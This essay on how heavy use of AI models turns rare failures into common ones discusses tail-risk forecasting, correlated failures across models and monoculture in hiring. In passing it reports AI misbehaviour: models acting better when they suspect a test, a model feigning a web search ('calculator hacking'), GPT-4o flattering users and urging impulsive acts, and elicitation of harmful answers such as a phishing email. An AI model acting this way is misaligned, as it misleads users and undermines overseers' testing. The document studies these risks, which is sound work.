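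On the whole, the number of organisations using AI has grown quickly, but they have been slow to give it more authority. A few years of fast growth cannot disprove a prediction about decades, especially if the hard part is reorganising work. They do weaken the inference that institutions will have time to adapt before a problem becomes widespread. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2010 flash crash as an example of successful adaptation, but the new trading limits it led to, such as circuit breakers that pause the market when prices move too sharply, came only after the crash had happened.

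### When capability and reach come apart

If better models always had more users, it would hardly matter whether capability or reach makes an impact systemic. But the two often diverge.

The most capable model may have very little reach, because its provider can restrict it to selected customers, for instance over security concerns, or charge so much that few others use it. A provider that runs a free chatbot pays for every answer, so it has good reason to give most users a cheaper and weaker model. The technology with the widest effects may be weaker still. The health-risk program that US health systems used on millions of patients, for example, only predicted costs. Many of the systems in Narayanan and Kapoor's collection are little more than a weighted sum of a few facts about a person. Officials may have found them easier to accept because anyone can inspect such a formula.

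The divergence is partly due to timing. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures of performance. A capability that a provider restricts today may therefore be available to anyone with a good home computer fairly soon. Access alone may be enough for someone who wants to do harm, while ordinary businesses still have to find a use for the model and learn to trust it.

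Capability is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for wide reach, and premises 1 and 2 hold only as a tendency. A better model is worth using for more tasks, but whether people use it also depends on its price, the software it comes with, the law and who is willing to trust it. Training compute, which EU law uses as a stand-in for capability, is an even less direct guide to reach. A regulator judging the harms of wide use would learn more from how many people use a model and which decisions they leave to it. Capability *by itself* makes a model's impact systemic only where a single user could do damage on a large scale.

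Greater capability may affect how deeply organisations rely on AI more than how many of them use it. Four fifths of the surveyed financial firms in Britain already have agents, but most of them do not let the agents act autonomously. If agents became reliable enough for banks to let them trade, the financial system could come to depend on them even if no more firms adopted AI.

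## How does heavy use turn rare failures into common ones?

Suppose a provider tests a new model in 10,000 conversations and finds nothing wrong. After the release, people have a billion conversations a day with it, so each day it gets 100,000 times as many chances to fail as it had in the test.

The expected harm from a model is N × p × h, where N is the number of uses, p is the chance that a single use fails, and h is the average harm per failure. This holds even if failures tend to occur together, because each use still adds p × h on average.

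If each use of a model fails with probability p, independently of the others, all N uses go well with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one fails is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a model failed in an average of one in 10 million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 failures daily. The provider would have to run about 30 million test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure before release.

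A test that finds no failures is weak evidence that a model has no rare ones. If none of 10,000 test conversations goes wrong, the provider can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion conversations a day, that could mean anything from no failures to about 300,000 a day.

If a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is one a day. The chance of at least one is about 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without any. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example but treats both the expected number and the chance as equal to one. Multiplying the number of queries (N) by the chance of harm per query (p) gives a good estimate of the chance of at least one harmful answer only when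 the product is small.

The result also depends on what counts as a use. An AI agent can make hundreds of calls to other software in a single task, so the number of uses can grow a lot even if the number of users stays the same. If a task takes 300 calls and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong, about 3% of such tasks will contain a mistake.

### More failures from a better model

If a better model fails a tenth as often per use but people use it twenty times as much, the number of failures doubles.

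A more capable model changes all three quantities. It makes fewer mistakes on any given task, which lowers p. People also use it for more tasks, which raises N, and trust it with more important ones, which raises h. A misread date in a summary may waste a minute of a nurse's time, but the same mistake by an agent that schedules operations could do much more harm to a patient. Suppose p falls tenfold while N rises fivefold and h fourfold. There would then be half as many failures, but twice as much total harm. And p may fall by less than tests suggest, because people move on to harder tasks, at which the model fails more often.

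N has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's products reached more than one billion people a week, according to the company's *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). On these numbers alone, p had to halve in less than a year and a half to keep the number of failures constant.

Individual users may also use AI more over time. Friar cites an OpenAI study of people on individual ChatGPT plans. Six months after signing up, they sent about 50% more messages a day than in their first month and had tried about twice as many distinct tasks. This doesn't prove that better models caused the increase, since people also get used to a product. OpenAI's own researchers now use 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

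### Why small tests miss rare failures

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer on one try and a harmful answer on another. Angell and colleagues tested five small open models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests, including one for help with a deceptive email to obtain someone's banking details. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness in its word choice, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

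Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one "harmful" answer from these errors alone. But the judge seems to have been more reliable than this, because even if every Olmo answer it flagged was harmless, the error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. Most of the increase for Llama is therefore probably real, unless the judge was much worse at assessing Llama's answers.

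Small changes in wording can also make failure much more likely. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase each request 25 times, with no attempt at trickery. For Phi-4, another of the five models, one rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. So p is an average over many different questions, and a few of them may cause most of the failures.

Tests may also give a wrong estimate of p because they don't resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked a model to tell tests from real conversations. It classified at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. A model that can tell the difference may behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

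Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose testing with real conversations instead. They take conversations that users had with an older model, remove identifying details and the last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. They use how often it misbehaves to forecast the rate after release, then compare that forecast with the real rate. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time.

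For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame this mainly on technical differences between the simulation and the real product. Even a perfect simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

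### Forecasting failures that the test did not produce

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, tries to predict rare failures from a small test. It measures how close each test query came to producing a failure and uses this to estimate how bad the worst query will be among many more.

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One way to estimate it is to send the same query many times and count the bad answers. Calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful sentence takes less compute. Queries with elicitation probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in a billion will both almost always pass an ordinary pass-or-fail test, so the test doesn't distinguish them, even though the first is far more worrying.

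Much of the risk after release comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow with the sample's size. For many quantities, the maximum follows one of three patterns, however the rest of the values are distributed. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores follow one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution. If so, the top score rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so plotting it against the logarithm of the number of queries gives a roughly straight line.

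To make a forecast, researchers take the ten highest scores from the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line to these points and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern holds, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then elicit the behaviour about once in 460 answers, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Someone who ran only the first 1,000 queries, with one answer each, would probably have seen no failures.

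Jones and colleagues use the same line to estimate the chance of at least one failure when each of many queries gets a single answer. The formula is the same as before, but each query has its own p. The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is particularly dangerous.

Researchers tested the forecasting method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a model wrote 100,000 different queries meant to draw out the answer. Using between 100 and 1,000 queries, the method forecast how likely the worst query in a set up to 900 times as large, with as many as 90,000 queries, was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% of cases when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

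The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by a lot. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method, and in a safety forecast it is worse to underestimate risk than to overestimate it.

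Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment to check whether the method works for any correct instructions rather than one fixed sentence. They collected at least 100 answers to each query. In cases where no test query had worked more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance that it would pick the bad option were off by five percentage points on average. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

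The method has several weaknesses. A line fitted to ten points depends a good deal on luck, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the pattern holds. The method also assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test, which fails when attackers adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues could check it only on numbers of queries small enough to run. They think it would extend to billions, but nobody has compared a forecast at that scale with actual results.

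Newer methods make small probabilities easier to measure. Angell and colleagues deliberately make an unsafe version of the model, collect harmful answers from it, and weight each one by how likely the original model would have been to give it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model, and it can replace the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues mostly relied on. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise suggests using its more precise estimates in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

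*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one answer in ten is rather long, one in ten of those is very long, and one in ten of those is extremely long, then one answer in 1,000 is extremely long, and each step is easy to measure. The researchers needed as few as 200 queries, but they generated the queries artificially and warn against reading the results as real-world frequencies. It is also still hard to find out what a very rare failure would look like. None of the earlier training methods compared in *PosteriorBench* (2026) beat a simple baseline at producing examples.

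### Small shares of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally. The groups overlap.

Platformer used a higher count of 800 million weekly users, so the 0.07% comes to 560,000 people. The same user count gives 1.2 million people for suicidal planning.

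OpenAI has not updated these shares in its main announcements since. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) mentions more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimates. If the old shares still applied to a billion people, they would come to 700,000 and 1.5 million. That assumption is very uncertain, because newer users may differ from earlier ones.

These shares are uncertain. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, false alarms would make up about 70% of the 0.07% of users flagged. The software also misses some people in a crisis.

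These figures also don't measure p, because a user in crisis counts as a failure only if the model responds badly. If it responded badly to 1% of the 560,000 people (an invented rate), that would still affect 5,600 people a week. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut by 65% the share of responses in difficult mental health conversations that fell short of the company's standards. The number of users has grown by only about a quarter since then, so p probably fell faster than N rose. If the improvement has lasted and nothing else has changed, there should be fewer bad responses now than before the update.

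### Would these people have been in distress anyway?

One objection is that any large group contains many people in distress. If one person in 1,000 has suicidal thoughts in a given week, a chatbot with a billion users will have a million users with such thoughts that week, even if it never affects anyone's mood. OpenAI makes the same point when it calls emotional distress "universally present in human societies".

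It's also likely that people in distress seek chatbots out. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or similar help. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had done so. Heavy chatbot use would therefore be correlated with poor mental health even if chatbots did no harm.

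The same problem affects much of the evidence for harm. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of Users*, covers a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that links extensive emotional use of chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worse symptoms and self-harm. The full headline includes the claim that chatbots "appear to be causing" such harm, but the link can also arise because people who feel worse use chatbots more. The paper also mentions possible benefits, such as less loneliness in the short term.

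The objection is right about the raw counts. In the formula, h must be the difference between what happened to a person and what would have happened without the chatbot. So h can be negative if the chatbot persuades someone to call a doctor. To estimate h, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without access, or the same people before and after a change in the model.

But the objection doesn't show that h is zero. Chatbots could plausibly make things worse by encouraging paranoid or grandiose ideas, as CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes. If this seriously harmed only one in 100 of the 560,000 people, thousands would be worse off each week. But if the chatbot helped two in 100 to a similar degree, it would do more good than harm overall. We can't tell from the published figures which is closer to the truth.

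### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update accidentally made GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check.

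The flattery was not rare, unlike the failures that Jones and colleagues forecast. A test could have produced it without millions of conversations, but OpenAI did not test for flattery before release. Its other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the small group of users who tried it liked it. A larger trial might only have produced more positive reactions. Forecasting would not have helped either, because somebody has to specify the behaviour first.

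Most people probably lost little by being told their plans were brilliant. In the formula, p was high and the average h was low, although h may have been much higher for someone with delusions. OpenAI has not estimated how many people the update harmed. It had given all ChatGPT users the same default personality, so one training decision changed the advice people received worldwide within two days.

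### Finding and fixing faults at scale

OpenAI undid the change about as quickly as it had made it. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If hundreds of millions of people each had a separate adviser with the same bad habit, nobody could have corrected them all that quickly.

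Heavy use also helps a provider find rare faults. If one failure in 50 leads to a complaint that the provider notices, about 50 failures occur on average before the provider learns of the fault, whatever the provider's size. At a failure rate of one in 10 million, a provider with a billion conversations a day would reach 50 failures in half a day. A provider with 10,000 conversations a day would take more than a century.

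A large provider also has better test data. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's own recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Learning of failures quickly helps a large provider less than it might seem. While it works on a fix, another 100 failures occur every day, whereas a small provider can take a month and will probably see none. The large provider also has to recognise the failures, which is hard if users enjoy them or never report them, and it can correct every copy only if it runs the model itself. If a single failure could kill many people, learning of the problem after the first 50 is too late.

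## Do many users of similar models fail together?

Suppose 1,000 firms use a model every day, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure each day. On average, ten firms a day will have one, whether or not the failures have a common cause. But how bad the worst day will be depends on the correlation between failures, ρ, which is 0 if the firms fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days.

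If n users each fail with probability p, and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the total number of failures is

n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent failures. The rest comes from pairs of users, because each user has n − 1 others whose failures tend to coincide with its own, and each of them adds ρp(1 − p) to the variance. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day is from the average.

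| Correlation ρ | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
| 1 | 10 | about 100 |

At ρ = 1, no firm fails on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all 1,000 fail. Several patterns can produce ρ = 0.1. In one, failures are independent on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth either all the firms fail or none do, with a 1% chance that all fail. All 1,000 then fail together about once every three years.

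Adding users doesn't remove this variation when failures are correlated. With a million firms, the standard deviation is only 1% of the average if failures are independent. At ρ = 0.1, it is still about three times the average, as it is with 1,000 firms.

Correlation does no extra harm if each failure does the same damage however many others occur that day. It does more harm when the firms that fail need the same help. If engineers can repair 50 failures a day, they can easily cope with independent failures, but when all 1,000 firms fail at once, 950 have to wait. People notice correlated failures sooner than scattered ones, which is a small advantage.

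Users who share a model give it different inputs and check its work differently, so sharing does not automatically make ρ large. Their failures coincide only when something affects many of them at once, such as a bad update or a provider outage.

Similar models can also fail together when one person deals with many firms. Suppose five banks each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If they err independently, all five reject only one good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model in the same way, all five reject the same one in ten. The total number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but when the banks err independently, nearly every good applicant can get a loan somewhere.

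### Two firms and one ranking

Sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse on normal days, not only when something unusual happens, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

Their model has two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, either with its own human evaluators or with an algorithm that both can use. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume the following:

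- A candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm can observe that value directly.
- The two firms' evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors, whereas the algorithm gives both firms exactly the same ranking.
- The firms choose in random order. Each takes the highest candidate left on its list, and candidates always accept.
- A more accurate ranking gives a better top choice on average, and accuracy can vary smoothly all the way up to a perfect ranking.

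The theorem also requires two conditions on ranking errors. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its second candidate. And the firm that chooses second must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate.

Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is an algorithm more accurate than they are that each firm would prefer to use regardless of what the other firm does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

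An invented example shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the human evaluators and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The evaluators therefore put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Competitor uses its own evaluators | Competitor uses the algorithm |
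|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 6.18 each. If both had kept their own evaluators, each would have got 6.21. When the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, which happens 12.7% of the time, neither firm hires that person. Two independent sets of evaluators both miss the best candidate only 11.6% of the time, because the second set sometimes picks the candidate the first set missed.

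The proof generalises this. If the algorithm were exactly as accurate as the evaluators, the firm choosing second would prefer an independent ranking to a copy of its competitor's. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose competitor uses it does equally well by using it too or by keeping its own evaluators. But the firm would do better with its own evaluators if the competitor also relied on evaluators, because the competitor would then take the best candidates less often. Both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm than if both did. This remains true if the algorithm improves slightly further, even though each firm then strictly prefers to adopt it.

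The losses can be very small. In a case with three firms, Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate an average value of about 0.551 for each firm with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In a two-firm example, the loss is about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a shared ranking can be better than an equally accurate independent one.

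The loss occurs only if the algorithm is somewhat better than the evaluators. If it is much better, both firms gain from using it, so this harm should shrink as models improve. The harm also depends on the firms competing with each other. Two hospitals that read different patients' X-rays don't take patients from each other, so neither loses when the other adopts the same accurate tool.

### Shared data and shared models

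*Picking on the Same Person* tested whether systems that share components also fail the same people. Its measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A value of 1 means no more joint failure than chance would produce. Dividing by the expected share keeps inaccurate systems from looking correlated merely because each fails often.

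In one set of experiments, small models learned to make two or three different predictions about each person, such as whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance. The models were trained either on the same people's records or on separate random samples of the same population. Training on the same records generally led to more joint failures, even though error rates were almost identical in the two setups.

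The results for foundation models were mixed. The researchers trained some detectors from scratch to find earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities, and built others on CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of captioned images. The detectors built on CLIP failed on the same photos less often than those trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suspect that the detectors trained from scratch learned quirks of the small celebrity dataset, and that CLIP's broader training weakened the influence of those quirks. In both the image tests and a set of language tests, joint failure was more common when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small final layer than when they retrained the whole model.

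Results about earrings may not carry over to loan decisions, and these models are tiny compared with today's. Still, the experiments show that sharing a base model does not always make products fail together. If leaving the base model unchanged is what makes failures coincide, a product that consists of a language model and a page of instructions is more worrying than a heavily retrained one, but the study did not test such products.

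### The same wrong answer

Firms could also use different models and still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for this in three datasets:

- 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models
- 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard
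- 20 models' ratings of how well 60 CVs fit 30 job descriptions

For the multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, it was 42%, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Two Helm models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

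Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for these factors. On Helm, the estimates imply that agreement rises from about 60% to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the corresponding increase is about five percentage points. This is the most direct evidence that greater capability, and not only wider use, could make failures coincide.

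These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. They can't be used as ρ in the variance formula, because ρ also depends on how often both models are wrong. Two excellent models might always make the same mistake but make only one a year. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may converge on them without having anything else in common. If the answer key contains errors, good models that both answer correctly will be counted as agreeing on a wrong answer.

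The researchers simulated a job market to see how correlated ratings would affect applicants. In one version, each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none, because every firm would pick the same quarter. Some of the people in the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, so their rejections were not necessarily mistakes.

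In a more realistic version, each firm could hire only one person and applicants chose between offers. Of the LLM-based arrangements, firms did worst when they all shared one model, because they hired fewer of the applicants humans had rated highest. They did best when each used one of the developers' latest models. These models were more correlated than a random selection, but their accuracy more than made up for this.

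Applicants who found a job did better under a shared model, because the same few people got offers from many firms and could take the one they liked best. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying to many firms. With random rankings, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about twice as likely under a shared model. Monoculture can therefore benefit some applicants, but not those whom every firm rejects. The number of jobs was fixed, so the choice of model mostly changed who got hired and where, not how many people found work. The "latest" models in the simulation dated from 2024.

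### How much agreement should we expect?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Nathanael Jo, Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan pose a serious challenge to the earlier work, arguing that the amount of monoculture people find depends on what they compare it with. Raghavan and Garg had both contributed to that work. Raghavan proved the theorem with Kleinberg, and Garg helped measure the correlated errors.

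Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 95% of the easy ones right and 25% of the hard ones. Each model is wrong on 40% of questions overall. If their failures were uncorrelated, both would be wrong on 16% of questions, but both are wrong on about 28%. Across the whole test, their failures have a correlation of about 0.5, although neither model influenced the other and they needn't share any data.

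Jo and colleagues repeated the measurement with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It sets the probability that model j gets item i right to Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ), where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how hard the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the sum into a probability. The researchers treated each answer option as an item, so the method can also account for wrong answers that models in general tend to choose. They then checked whether models still erred together more often than these probabilities predict.

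Most of the correlation disappeared on essentially the same data that Kim and colleagues used. For some pairs of Helm models, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That doesn't settle the matter, because nobody knows beforehand how hard a question is. The method estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, it counts the questions in that blind spot as hard and the shared fault doesn't show up in the results. When the researchers looked only at OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models, which got some of the supposedly hard questions right. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible comparison can explain away any pattern of agreement.

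The researchers cannot tell whether the Helm models form a monoculture. They conclude that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models, because these fall into two clusters that correspond more closely to who built the models than to which subjects the models are good at. They advise deciding in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as normal, then checking whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

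Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reports what looks like an even larger drop. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median agreement beyond chance was 0.498, while the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. This study deserves less weight. The two numbers come from different measures, so the difference between them doesn't show how far any one quantity fell. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared, and others can't rerun the whole analysis from the published files. The adjustment again estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so it too could hide a shared blind spot.

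In a separate test with ten models and 1,500 new questions, Zinner did find a small positive correlation between models from different developers after the adjustment. This result is more useful because the test's design avoids the problem of missing pairs. It also fits the view that shared difficulty explains much, but not all, of the agreement between models.

### Difficult cases and the people in them

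An applicant rejected by every employer is in the same position whether the models share a flaw or the CV is hard for all of them to read. The cause doesn't matter in the variance formula either, because ρ is the total correlation between failures. Adjusting for difficulty helps to identify why models fail together, but it doesn't reduce the number of joint failures.

How to address shared failures depends on their cause. An employer can avoid a flaw in one model by switching to another, but switching won't help with cases that are hard for all models. For those, the employer needs better data or a person to review them.

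Sharing training data can make some people hard for every model to judge. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) measures harm as the chance that all k models misjudge the same person. In one of its examples, the data that every developer uses includes nobody from a small group of qualified people. All k models may then reject every member of the group, however accurate they are for everybody else. Suppose the group makes up 0.1% of the population. The chance that a shared dataset of 1,000 people includes nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 5,000 people in the dataset, the chance falls to under 1%.

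Training more models on the same 1,000 people wouldn't help, because the data contain no evidence about the group. Separate datasets would help a lot. If a model trained on its own data misjudges someone with probability q, k such models all misjudge that person with probability qᵏ. Cohen and colleagues study simple yes-or-no classifiers rather than language models, but their example shows a gap in the reassuring results above. An analysis like Jo and colleagues' would presumably list the missing group's cases as "hard", although they are hard only because every model was trained on the same data.

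Whether AI makes things worse also depends on what it replaces. Human recruiters also share prejudices and find some CVs confusing. If they already reject the same people as each other, a language model that rejects those people too adds no new joint harm. None of these leaderboard studies compares the models with the people who would otherwise make the decisions.

### Do AI errors spread to human forecasts?

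Forecasting allows models to be compared with people. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The answers were already known. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors.

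If three forecasts have equal variance and this correlation, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts would, so asking a second and third chatbot would be barely better than asking one. The formula is k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. Spiro's figure of 1.3 is the limit for an unlimited number of such models.

But part of the 0.77 correlation is built into the measure, because all three models face the same outcome. Three forecasters who know nothing and always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would be wrong by the same amount in the same direction each time. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this comes from other research and may not be comparable. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training, though leaving out the cases where this was most likely hardly changed the correlation.

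Spiro then checked whether these errors had spread to people. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first one after 1 February 2023. The community had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards the actual outcomes. After accounting for this, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models.

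This is only weak evidence that no influence exists. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus forecasters are much more accurate than the models in the study, so they have little reason to copy them. The "after" forecasts came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, before people could consult GPT-4o or the other models whose errors Spiro measured. A chatbot did shift individual writers' opinions in the study that Bengio and colleagues cite, so some influence is possible.

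Spiro also found that human errors from before ChatGPT correlated with the models' errors at 0.87 across five subject areas. Both people and models overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by about 25 percentage points. The models may have learned such biases from human writing. Five subject areas are too few to be sure, but if this is right, a model is more likely to confirm errors people already make than to introduce new ones.

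### Herding in simulated markets

In finance, people worry that AI agents will all sell at once. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested this by having AI agents play investors in a fund. Of the 50 investors, 30 can redeem their shares early. Redeeming pays 1 for certain. Staying pays up to 2θ, where θ measures the strength of the economy, but each early redemption forces the fund to sell assets at a loss, which falls on those who stay.

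At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if the 29 others also stay, but only about 0.79 if they all redeem, so it makes sense to do whatever the others do. Below θ = 0.5 everyone should redeem, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay. Between those values, a complete run and no run are both possible in theory.

Anand and colleagues compared Q-learning agents with 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 language model. The Q-learning agents start with no knowledge and learn by trial and error over 500,000 rounds, much as some trading algorithms do. Each copy of R1 reads a description of the game and decides once.

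In one version of the game, the fund can fail completely and pay nothing to those who stayed, but the average return is the same as before. The Q-learning agents in this version nearly always redeemed together, even when staying was clearly better. Each failure lowers an agent's estimate of what staying is worth. Once the estimate falls below 1, the agent mostly stops staying, so it rarely gets the returns that would correct the estimate. This can happen without the agents copying one another, because they all learn in the same way and develop the same bias.

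The language models did not herd in this way. They all redeemed when the economy was weak and all stayed when it was strong, and the risk of complete failure barely affected their decisions. In the middle range they split, although all 30 were copies of the same model, with the same instructions and with settings meant to minimise randomness. Some expected the other copies to stay, while some expected them to redeem. Anand and colleagues explain in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the research, that theory doesn't favour one outcome in this range either. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, they all reasoned in the same way, and their decisions closely matched the theory.

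So identical models don't necessarily make identical decisions, and a narrow trading algorithm may be more prone to herding than a general-purpose model. But this evidence comes from a single language model playing a game once, with a full description of the payoffs.

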